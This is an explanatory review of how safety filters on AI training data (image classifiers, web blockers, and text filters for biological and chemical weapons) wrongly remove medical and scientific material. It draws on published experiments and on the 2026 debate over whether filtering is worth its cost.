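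Reweighting the remaining pictures can't replace the ones a filter removed. If a filter keeps five of 100 pictures of a surgical technique, a weight of 20 restores the technique's share of the training data, but the model still learns from the same five pictures. If the filter keeps none, there is nothing to reweight. This matters more for a technique that appears in only a few hundred pictures than for a subject as common as women.

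### Medical pictures and the wording of policies

Classifiers flag some harmless medical pictures partly because the policies they follow define harmful content broadly enough to include them. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that sorts pictures according to written definitions. "Violence" includes pictures of injuries, "Grotesque" includes ugly scars and body lesions, and "Shocking" includes "disturbing medical procedures or conditions", so a textbook photograph of an infected wound fits at least one of these categories.

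The definition of sexual content makes an exception for nudity in an educational or artistic setting, but the definition of violence has no such exception. To build their main dataset, Xu and colleagues gave four AI models the definition of a category and kept a picture only if all four agreed that it belonged there. Any gap in a definition therefore affects the labels and the classifier trained on them.

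*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used an even broader category. The benchmark follows the 11 headings of OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, including public and personal health. That heading covers the diagnosis, treatment and prevention of disease, and the version that Xu and colleagues used also lists vaccination and hygiene. Read literally, it covers a poster about washing hands. OpenAI wrote the policy for pictures that users asked DALL·E to make, and a developer who applied it to training data would discard most medical education pictures. Qu and colleagues also note that Google's SafeSearch, a commercial tool, has "medical" as one of its five categories of unsafe content.

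Some policies exempt medical pictures. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that must adapt to different rules, lists severe skin conditions and internal organs as reasons to flag a picture, but exempts medical illustrations, anatomical charts, pathological diagrams and health education material. An anatomy poster clearly qualifies for the exemption, but it is less clear whether a dermatologist's photograph of a rash does, because it is neither a chart nor obviously made for teaching.

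### False positives on unusual but legitimate pictures

No one appears to have published a false positive rate for surgical or dermatological photographs. The closest substitutes are tests on other legitimate pictures that resemble unsafe ones.

Qu and colleagues collected the pictures in *UnsafeBench* by searching a web dataset and a gallery of AI-generated art for 158 unsafe keywords. They labeled 4,048 of the results unsafe and 6,098 safe. The safe pictures are useful here because they mostly resemble unsafe ones, so classifiers should wrongly flag them more often than random web pictures. The labels are uncertain, since agreement between the annotators was moderate (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

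Qu and colleagues report false positive rates only for the hate category. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe pictures, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, flagged 42.5%. The researchers counted refusals to answer as flags, which may have raised GPT-4V's rate.

They give only F1 scores for health, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision and recall are both high. The four classifiers that covered health scored between 0.14 and 0.41 on pictures from the web. These scores are poor, but they don't show whether the classifiers flagged harmless medical pictures or missed ones the annotators considered unsafe. The labels may also be part of the problem, because the definition is so broad.

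Xu and colleagues later tested five models on *UnsafeBench* and reported false positive rates across all categories, from 6.9% for GPT-4o to 39.1% for InternVL 2.5, an open model. Their own classifier wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe pictures, compared with 3.3% on a test set they had assembled themselves, so a false positive rate from one collection is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Art poses a similar problem to anatomy because both show bare bodies for reasons other than arousal. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three sexual-content classifiers, which flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of works from WikiArt, an online art collection, and between 21.5% and 47.9% of a set of censored contemporary art. The study counted every work as safe, so it treated every flag as an error. Classifiers could flag anatomical drawings much less often,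 because these usually lack the poses and settings of a painted nude.

Safety filters sometimes block pictures used in psychology research. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) sent AI models 1,676 pictures from three collections that researchers use to study emotion. The filters around Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 (about 5%), and those around GPT-4.1 blocked 34. All 34 came from one older collection of 692 pictures, some of which contain nudity. Three newer models from the same companies blocked none.

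These filters acted on users' requests, not training data, but the result shows how much a company's choices can change between versions. It also suggests that error rates from 2024 and 2025 may overstate how often today's best models make mistakes. However, those models may be too expensive for filtering a whole dataset. In 2024, Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V. At that price, checking all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool would have cost about $256 million. Prices vary widely between models, but developers still have good reason to use small, cheap classifiers for the first pass.

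### Harmless guides and infographics

Classifiers have handled instructional pictures better in tests. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as a diagram that makes a harmful procedure easier to follow. It compared 500 harmful AI-generated pictures with 200 harmless ones, which included guides, infographics, comics, notices and app screens.

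Most of the safety detectors flagged none of the harmless pictures. ImageGuard flagged 1%, and Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.5%. But the dedicated detectors also missed most of the harmful pictures, catching between 1.6% and 44% of them. ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6%, so its flags barely distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones on this test.

Zhu and colleagues tested a stricter method, in which GPT-5.4 checked separately whether a picture contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantive and whether the visual design supported that harm, with an exception for harmless contexts. This method caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures and flagged none of the 200 harmless ones. A classifier that examines a picture's purpose can evidently catch most harmful pictures without rejecting every diagram.

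The harmless pictures were probably easy to classify, though. Zhu and colleagues generated them with an AI model and designed them around everyday, educational and administrative scenes. They matched them to the harmful pictures by format, such as a guide with a guide, but not by subject. A harder test would compare a dangerous chemistry diagram with a page from a chemistry textbook. The researchers give no separate figures for medical or laboratory pictures. And with only 200 pictures, finding no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would remove many harmless pictures from a dataset of billions.

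### Weapons and laboratory scenes

Tests of weapons recognition mostly measure whether a classifier can find a gun or a knife, and often reveal little about how it handles harmless pictures. Xu and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero for every model on one weapons dataset, but that dataset contains no harmless pictures, so the zeros don't show whether the models would flag them wrongly. On their own larger test set, *SafeVision* wrongly put 0.4% of pictures from other categories under weapons and substance abuse, compared with 3.3% for GPT-4o. Many of those pictures were unsafe in some other way, and the results don't show how many were of tools, scalpels or machinery.

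The definition covers any picture that contains a weapon, such as a knife or gun, so it might include a photograph of a chef at work.

Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons may confuse harmless laboratories with dangerous ones, but this is an inference that no public test has confirmed. It rests on research into classifiers for sexual content, where faces, hands and food caused mistakes and adding more neutral examples removed some of them. Developers would train a weapons classifier in much the same way, probably with few truly hazardous pictures. Gloves, fume hoods and glassware would be common in those pictures and rare in a random sample of safe ones, so the classifier could wrongly flag harmless pictures that contain them.

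The sexual-content results don't necessarily apply to laboratory pictures, because the cues are different. Gloves and lab coats cover the skin that seems to raise scores in those classifiers. CLIP-classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so it would almost certainly keep a photograph of a flask on a bench. CLIP-distance is less predictable. It mistakes sausages and donuts for sexual content, so it might also flag tubing or rubber seals.

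Sexual-content and violence filters are therefore more likely to remove harmless medical pictures than harmless chemistry pictures. A filter for weapons-related laboratories would probably do the opposite, and a developer who used both kinds of filter could lose pictures from both fields.

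## How many legitimate pictures could a laboratory or weapons filter remove?

Nobody has published a count for a filter of this kind, so the number has to be calculated from five inputs: how many pictures are hazardous, how many are scientific, what share of the hazardous ones the filter catches, and how often it wrongly removes scientific pictures and ordinary ones. The example below uses invented values for all five. Only the number of scientific pictures can be partly checked against published data.

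### A filter applied to a billion pictures

Suppose a corpus holds 1 billion pictures, of which 1,000 are hazardous and 10 million are harmless scientific images, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones. The filter rarely flags ordinary pictures by mistake but often flags scientific ones, because laboratory pictures resemble its unsafe examples.

| | In the corpus | Share removed | Number removed |
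|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Harmless, scientific | 10,000,000 | 30% | 3,000,000 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 989,999,000 | 0.1% | 989,999 |
| All pictures | 1,000,000,000 | 0.4% | 3,990,949 |

The filter removes 0.4% of the corpus but 30% of its scientific imagery, and only about one in 4,200 of the pictures it removes is hazardous. As in the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, the overall false positive rate (0.4% here) doesn't show how much of the scientific imagery is removed.

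The 30% figure is a guess. Classifiers for sexual content have wrongly flagged between about 0.01% and nearly half of the harmless pictures in a set, depending on the classifier and the set, so 30% is possible but on the high side.

Anyone who looked at the discarded pictures would easily notice the loss. Three quarters of them are scientific, so a random sample of 20 would include about 15 scientific ones.

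For the general formula, let *h* be the hazardous share of the corpus and *s* the scientific share. Let *r* be the recall, *a* the false positive rate on scientific pictures and *b* the rate on ordinary ones. Then:

- share of the corpus removed = *rh* + *as* + *b*(1 − *h* − *s*)
- precision = *rh* / (share of the corpus removed)

The middle term, *as*, is the scientific loss as a share of the corpus. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.3%.

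The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of scientific pictures removed when a developer reports only an overall false positive rate. If that rate is *F*, and hazardous pictures are very rare, the false positive rate on scientific pictures can be as high as *F* / *s*. With *F* at 0.4% and *s* at 1%, the filter could have removed up to 40% of the scientific pictures. With *F* at 1%, it could have removed all of them.

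### The same sum within science

The 30% is an average, so the filter could remove some kinds of scientific picture more often than others. If 1 million of the 10 million scientific pictures show glassware and the filter removes 90% of them, it discards 900,000. If it also removes 23.3% of the other 9 million, it discards about 2.1 million more, for the same total of 3 million. Glassware then falls from 10% of the scientific pictures to about 1.4%, or 100,000 of the remaining 7 million.

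A developer who measured the false positive rate on science pictures as a whole would see 30% in both cases. Measuring glassware separately would reveal the difference, but the 90% could itself be an average of different rates for groups such as school flasks and industrial reactors. The developer has to decide in advance which groups to check.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

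| Change | Scientific pictures removed | All pictures removed | Hazardous among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 4.0 million | 1 in 4,200 |
| Science is 0.1% of the corpus | 300,000 | 1.3 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| Science is 10% of the corpus | 30 million | 30.9 million | 1 in 32,500 |
| Filter removes 3% of scientific pictures | 300,000 | 1.3 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| Filter removes 1% of ordinary pictures | 3 million | 12.9 million | 1 in 13,600 |
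| Recall is 50% | 3 million | 4.0 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Corpus holds 100,000 hazardous pictures | 3 million | 4.1 million | 1 in 43 |

The filter removes 30% of scientific pictures in every row except the one that changes its error rate on those pictures. Estimating the share of scientific pictures a filter removes therefore requires measuring that error rate, but not knowing how many hazardous pictures the web contains.

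The number of hazardous pictures matters when deciding whether the loss of legitimate ones is worth accepting. Removing 3 million scientific pictures is much harder to justify if the filter catches 950 hazardous pictures than if it catches 95,000. Even catching 95,000 might not justify the loss if a more careful filter would catch nearly as many while removing fewer scientific pictures.

Recall hardly affects the totals. Cutting it from 95% to 50% spares 450 pictures out of about 4 million, all of them hazardous.

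A filter that doesn't analyze the pictures can remove more of them than the one in the example. Hong and colleagues suggested dropping every website with an unsafe label, which would remove an estimated 1.03% of CommonPool, or about 130 million pairs, compared with about 51 million at the example's rate of 0.4%.

### How much of the web's imagery is scientific?

No published figure can simply replace the assumed 1%. The available estimates count different things, and some count documents instead of pictures.

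The most detailed breakdown comes from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), by the makers of the Apertus family of open Swiss models. They used CLIP to sort about 1% of the pictures in each of six datasets, including a version of DataComp-1B with new captions, into 26 types of graphic and 35 types of photograph. Most datasets were split roughly evenly between graphics and photographs. Scientific plots and "scientific / technical imagery" were among the overrepresented types of graphic, while insects and astronomy were a relatively small share of all images.

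As a rough estimate, if graphics are half of the pictures and are split equally among the 26 types, each type makes up about 1.9% of the total. Two types with more than an equal share would together exceed 3.8%, several times the assumed 1%.

I would not put much weight on that figure, however.

The description covers all six datasets together, one of which consists of figures from scientific papers. CLIP also makes mistakes at this kind of sorting. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) found it unreliable for telling photographs from drawings and graphic designs, and switched to a larger model.

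Studies of web documents give less direct evidence. *OBELICS* (2023) reports a manual check of 250 documents, in which 29% contained graphics such as drawings and cartoons, and 5% contained images of structured text such as slides, tables and scans. In *OmniCorpus* (2024), a statistical model sorted the words of 100,000 documents into 20 topics, and one labeled "Educational Initiatives" accounted for 11.74%. Its typical words include "program", "schools", "campus" and "vision", which suggests pages about educational institutions more than pages that teach science.

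The share of scientific pictures in a collection depends heavily on its source. *MINT-1T* (2024) found that most of its PDF documents were related to science, whereas most documents in *OBELICS*, a collection of web pages, were related to the humanities and social sciences. Adding PDFs to a web crawl could raise the scientific share well above 1%, and the same filter would then remove many more scientific pictures.

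The count also depends on whether it includes all scientific pictures or only medical ones. *BIOMEDICA* (2025) gathered 24 million image-caption pairs from biomedical papers, and 57% of the images were plots and charts. For *MedPMC* (2026), five annotators checked a sample of *BIOMEDICA*'s single-panel images and judged 80.3% non-medical. Nearly all of these pictures are scientific in the broad sense, but only about a fifth of the sample would count as medical.

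A filter that reacts to laboratory scenes would probably keep most plots, so the 30% loss would fall mainly on other pictures. If the scientific pictures in the example had the same mix as *BIOMEDICA* and the filter kept every plot, it would have to remove about 70% of the 43% that are not plots to reach 30% overall (0.30 / 0.43).

A single field can make up a tiny share of a training corpus. *Quilt-1M* (2023), which built a dataset for histopathology (the study of diseased tissue under a microscope), searched LAION-5B for image-text pairs similar to 1,000 known examples. After removing duplicates and text in other languages, it had 22,682 English pairs, or about 4.5 for every million in LAION-5B. The search may have missed some relevant pairs and included some irrelevant ones. At 4.5 per million, the corpus of 1 billion pictures would hold about 4,500 from histopathology. Even if a filter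 removed all of them, they would make up only about 0.1% of the 4 million discarded pictures. A random sample of 20 discarded pictures, or even 200, would probably contain none.

A share of 1% is therefore still a reasonable assumption for illustration. It may be too low if every chart counts as science, and it is probably too high if only photographs of laboratories count.

### When any one detector can remove a picture

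A developer who worries about missing something can run several detectors and discard a picture if any of them flags it. A harmless picture then survives only if every detector passes it. With false positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, and independent errors, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)

Three detectors that each wrongly flag 10% of scientific pictures would together remove 27.1% of them (1 − 0.9³) if their errors were independent. The combined rate would be 10% if all three wrongly flagged the same pictures, and 30% if no two wrongly flagged the same one.

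The rule is attractive because recall rises in the same way. Three independent detectors that each catch 80% of hazardous pictures would together catch 99.2%. But detectors have to differ to catch what the others miss, and those differences also make them likely to flag different legitimate pictures by mistake.

Together, the three sexual-content classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited would have removed between 7.5% (the highest single rate) and 12.8% (the sum of all three rates) of the harmless GCC pictures. The true figure was probably nearer 12.8%, because the classifiers responded to different things. Three weapons classifiers might overlap more in what they remove if their developers trained them all on similar pictures of glassware.

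Aubin and colleagues built MONET, an open dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training image generators. They ran two public detectors of sexual content, Falcon and Bumble, and one of their own, and removed every picture that at least one detector flagged. This removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of a pool of 121.1 million. They had already dropped 1.29 million that were missing from a version of LAION that its makers had checked for safety. The two steps together account for the 2.1% reduction they report for safety filtering.

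Aubin and colleagues accepted some false positives to miss fewer unsafe pictures, and they acknowledge that the filtering may have discarded safe ones. The pictures they found just above Bumble's threshold were mainly mildly unsafe or even safe, and the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings. Many of the pictures that Falcon rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

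The paper gives no false positive rate, so the number of harmless pictures among the 1.19 million removed is unknown. The researchers looked for unsafe pictures that the detectors had missed by inspecting the closest matches to a small set of known examples, and found none. They report no similar search for harmless pictures among those removed.

Their watermark filter followed the same rule. Its first detector removed 2.70 million pictures, and the second removed about 660,000 more, an increase of roughly a quarter.

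Removing near-duplicates, a step unrelated to safety, can also remove scientific pictures. Aubin and colleagues compared pictures with a copy-detection model and dropped one of any pair whose similarity was at least 0.75. Two bar charts with the same template but completely different data scored 0.92. The Apertus developers used a simpler method, which removed valid pages from document collections because different pages can share a layout. They stopped using it on later document datasets.

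### What happened when pornography blockers became stricter

The clearest evidence on how much legitimate material stricter settings remove is more than 20 years old and concerns websites. In 2000 the US Congress made some federal funding for schools and libraries depend on installing software to block pornography. Two years later, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested such software in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*

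They imitated teenagers' searches, 24 on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven blocking products, each at two or three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
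| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The moderate setting blocked about 15 more of the 516 pornographic sites than the least restrictive setting, and about 90 more of the 2,467 health sites. The most restrictive setting blocked only about five more pornographic sites than the moderate one, but about 470 more health sites. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

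The losses behind these averages were also uneven, as in the glassware example. Even at the least restrictive setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some search terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay". They blocked 9% of safe-sex information at that setting and 50% at the most restrictive, according to NetFamilyNews' *Calibrated Internet filtering* (2002).

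The same trade-off would be far worse in a corpus where hazards are rare. In the invented corpus, raising recall by one percentage point would catch 10 more hazardous pictures. If that change also raised the false positive rate on science by 19 points, as the last step did for health sites, the filter would remove another 1.9 million scientific pictures.

There is no reason to expect an image filter to produce those exact numbers. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked only pornography, so the stricter settings may have blocked more subjects as well as applying a lower threshold, in which case part of the extra loss came from the broader policy. A modern classifier might also separate laboratories from weapons work better than those products separated health advice from pornography.

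The Kaiser Family Foundation, which sponsored the study, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that the filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided that they were not at their most restrictive settings. But of 20 school districts and library systems that used filters, only one had set them to the least restrictive level, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

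## What have text filters for biological and chemical hazards cost?

Text filters offer the closest evidence on how a weapons filter affects a model's useful knowledge, because researchers have trained language models from scratch with and without them and compared the results. Moderate filters left scores on standard tests almost unchanged, while broad or aggressive ones weakened models in chemistry, biology and medicine. Researchers disagree about whether a filter mild enough to avoid weakening models in those subjects removes enough dangerous knowledge to be worth using.

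### An early word list

The best-known early text filter targeted obscenity. Google built C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, and dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with about 6% of pages in English associated with White speakers.

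A word list cannot distinguish a medical page from a pornographic one when both use the same word. The audit counted discarded pages but did not compare models trained with and without the list, so it does not show how much a model loses when those pages are removed.

### How EleutherAI filtered biology

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, EleutherAI and its partners wanted a language model with knowledge of ordinary biology but little knowledge of biological threats. They began with about 24,000 research papers that the makers of the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) test had selected. The papers and the test's questions cover dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic methods, and serve as fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

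The researchers had a language model read 15,231 of these papers, extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then check whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in threat-related papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology papers. A random sample of 100 terms from the final list of 6,178 includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "vertebrate cells" and the brand name of a kit for extracting DNA from blood and tissue.

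Any document with at least two listed terms then went to a classifier that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labeled documents. They discarded anything it scored above 0.0105, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. Long documents were more likely to be discarded, because the classifier scored them in chunks and a single chunk above the threshold was enough to remove the whole document.

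The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They started with 500 billion tokens of web text, or about 410 million documents. In a final stage, they added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and worked questions.

For one model, the keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the final stage. Another model used the list alone in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where the filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list flagged. It often cleared flagged pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but seldom cleared flagged academic papers.

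With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the same two steps removed only 2.02% of the final-stage documents. EleutherAI released a model trained on data filtered at the higher cut-off but left it out of the main comparisons.

### Crohn's disease and a basketball tournament

The researchers tested the keyword list on labeled research papers and rewritten versions of them. The list caught 98% of the threat-related documents, and 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The researchers did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the training data itself, because labeling enough documents would have been too difficult.

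These figures also imply a false positive rate of roughly 53%. The test set held 9,782 threat-related documents and 12,884 harmless ones, most of them from general biology. The list caught about 9,590 of the threat-related documents. Since these were 58.3% of everything it flagged, it must also have flagged about 6,860 harmless ones. The same list flagged only 8.42% of ordinary web documents.

Precision fell to 44% on a larger test set that included web pages. Part of that drop occurred because the researchers chose only web pages that the list had already flagged. But both test sets had a much higher share of threat-related material than the web does, so precision on a real crawl is probably even lower.

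EleutherAI published a few randomly chosen documents that the two-step filter had removed from the final stage. One is the abstract of a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Another is a Wikipedia article on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, which organizers canceled after the first day because of COVID-19. The filter also removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied.

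Removing the basketball article is plainly a mistake, but a model loses only some sports history without it. The Crohn's review is closer to the filter's target because it discusses bacteria and viruses that might cause disease. But a policy against biological weapons would still allow it, and losing thousands of papers like it could weaken a model's knowledge of medicine.

The researchers concluded that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They found that pandemic pages were a common source of mistakes and that most of the StackExchange pages they looked at probably should have stayed. The great majority of the documents removed from the final stage came from a collection of academic papers.

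### What the filtered models lost

| | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, with classifier in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

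Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second row's test, the model could not compare the options with one another, which makes guessing harder. Both filtered models scored close to chance on that test.

The two filters suppressed threat-related knowledge about equally well, but the keyword-only filter removed almost twice as many final-stage documents. Its model also scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the model whose filter included the classifier. That gap may be noise, because EleutherAI reports the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.9% in one comparison and 45.7% in another.

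The researchers also scored high-school and college biology separately, and they describe the effects on general performance, including these subjects, as minor. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both the biology score and the score for unrelated subjects, because those two topics overlap with the threat-related test. If filtering left a model without virology knowledge that an ordinary doctor needs, neither score would reflect the loss.

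The filter's small effect on general performance may also depend on how the researchers replaced what they removed. In the final stage, they filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. They acknowledge that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

Cost is a weaker objection to filtering, because building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

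In return, filtering made the models' knowledge of biological threats hard to restore, even with further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic of a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

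On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by about a third. Without subtracting the score expected from guessing, the drop is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. The subtraction is reasonable because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, and at the limits of both ranges the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

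By the same calculation, EleutherAI's filter with the classifier removed about half of its model's advantage on the multiple-choice test and 84% on the version that scored each answer separately. Anthropic's filter seems to have removed less, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and models.

At the chosen threshold, the filter did not significantly lower scores on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or harmless chemistry and biology questions, although the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues also tried other thresholds and found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. They show this loss as a set of curves and give no single figure for it. A developer who wanted to remove more than a third of the model's advantage would have to decide how much of this loss to accept.

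The experiment also showed that a classifier's test results can be very misleading. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they used AI models to write some. The harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the hazardous ones were answers to WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94.

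Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check after the small model. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, and the small model worked better alone. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the ones the AI models wrote.

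They also reviewed a sample of the documents their classifiers had flagged and judged that these matched what they wanted to remove. That is a much better result than EleutherAI found in its random samples, but they give no count or error rate.

### A narrow filter and a broad one

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter for one subject with a filter that also covers related subjects, which neither of the experiments above did. It used English Wikipedia, with all of biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The narrow filter removed articles that Wikipedia's own classifier had labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

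The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on each version and measured how well it predicted articles it had not seen. These scores are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 67% means a model trained on unfiltered data could have predicted the articles equally well with 67% less computing. The table includes a third method, gradient masking.

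| Compute penalty | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (meant to be lost) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The broad filter suppressed biology only slightly more than the narrow filter did, but it removed most of the model's progress in medicine and chemistry. It raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point and the penalty on neighboring sciences by 60. When the researchers trained the models on biology again, the broad filter's model took 350 steps to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 325 for the narrow filter's model.

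Even the narrow filter caused a 7% penalty in the neighboring sciences, because biology articles also help a model learn medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues expect a larger penalty with a perfect biology filter, which would also remove the biology that the narrow one missed. The penalties in the last row are negative because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and so trained on more text about other subjects.

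Gradient masking keeps the biology articles in the training data but confines what the model learns from them. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter. The method uses it as follows:

1. The researchers reserve a small part of the model for biology. In each layer this is one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units.
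2. When the model reads an article labeled as biology, they set the gradients for everything outside the reserved part to zero, so that only the reserved part learns.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switch the reserved part off, which teaches the rest of the model to work without it.
4. They train on the remaining articles in the usual way.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, and most of the biology disappears.

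The method is meant to tolerate labeling mistakes, which are a serious problem for filters. Shilov and colleagues cite the 44% precision of EleutherAI's keyword list as an example. In a separate test, they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. Even when they left some Spanish stories unlabeled, the model stored what it learned from them mainly in the reserved part. A developer who can tolerate some missed hazards has less reason to discard whole neighboring subjects.

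The researchers argue that masking removes more biology than either filter for any given level of performance on other subjects. But masking weakened the finished models in medicine, chemistry and environment far more than the narrow filter did (38% compared with 7%). The narrow filter was therefore the best of the three for a developer whose priority is keeping those subjects.

These results may not hold for large models. Shilov and colleagues' model was about 27 times smaller than EleutherAI's, and they tested how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer questions or help with research. Biology also makes up a much larger share of Wikipedia than weapons-related material does of the web.

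Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version that gives each of four subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, its own removable module. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out. But Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or removable modules to separate cleanly.

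### The dispute of early 2026

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering has a strong appeal, because if a model never learned the dangerous material, nobody could extract it by tricking the model or stealing its parameters.

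Removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect on what Anthropic's models could do. Broader filters had mixed results, and Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make models much less useful for science, and it was unclear to Anthropic whether the reduction in risk would justify it. Wei also argued that gaps in training matter less as models increasingly look things up. Anthropic preferred to rely on classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

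Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the public needed more evidence before accepting this. O'Brien asked how much harmless knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several steps. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, whether its tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's post contained no figures that would answer these questions.

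The published experiments partly support both sides. Anthropic's 2025 result, a drop of 2.9 points with no significant decline in other subjects, fits Wei's description of a weak effect. The result of the broad filter on Wikipedia fits the warning about lost science. But EleutherAI's filter brought a larger share of threat-related knowledge close to chance, and O'Brien wrote that it did so without notably harming knowledge of ordinary biology.

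Model size might explain the difference, since a more capable model may be able to work out missing facts from what it knows, but there is some evidence against this. In Anthropic's tests with removable modules, the gap between models with and without a module grew as the models got larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, also reports a stronger effect at larger scale. However, the module tests measured only how well models predicted text, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. It is harder to determine whether a filter can stop a leading model from giving practical help.

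The two sides largely agree that filtering alone cannot protect a model that has a search tool. EleutherAI's filtered models could use hazardous information once someone supplied it.

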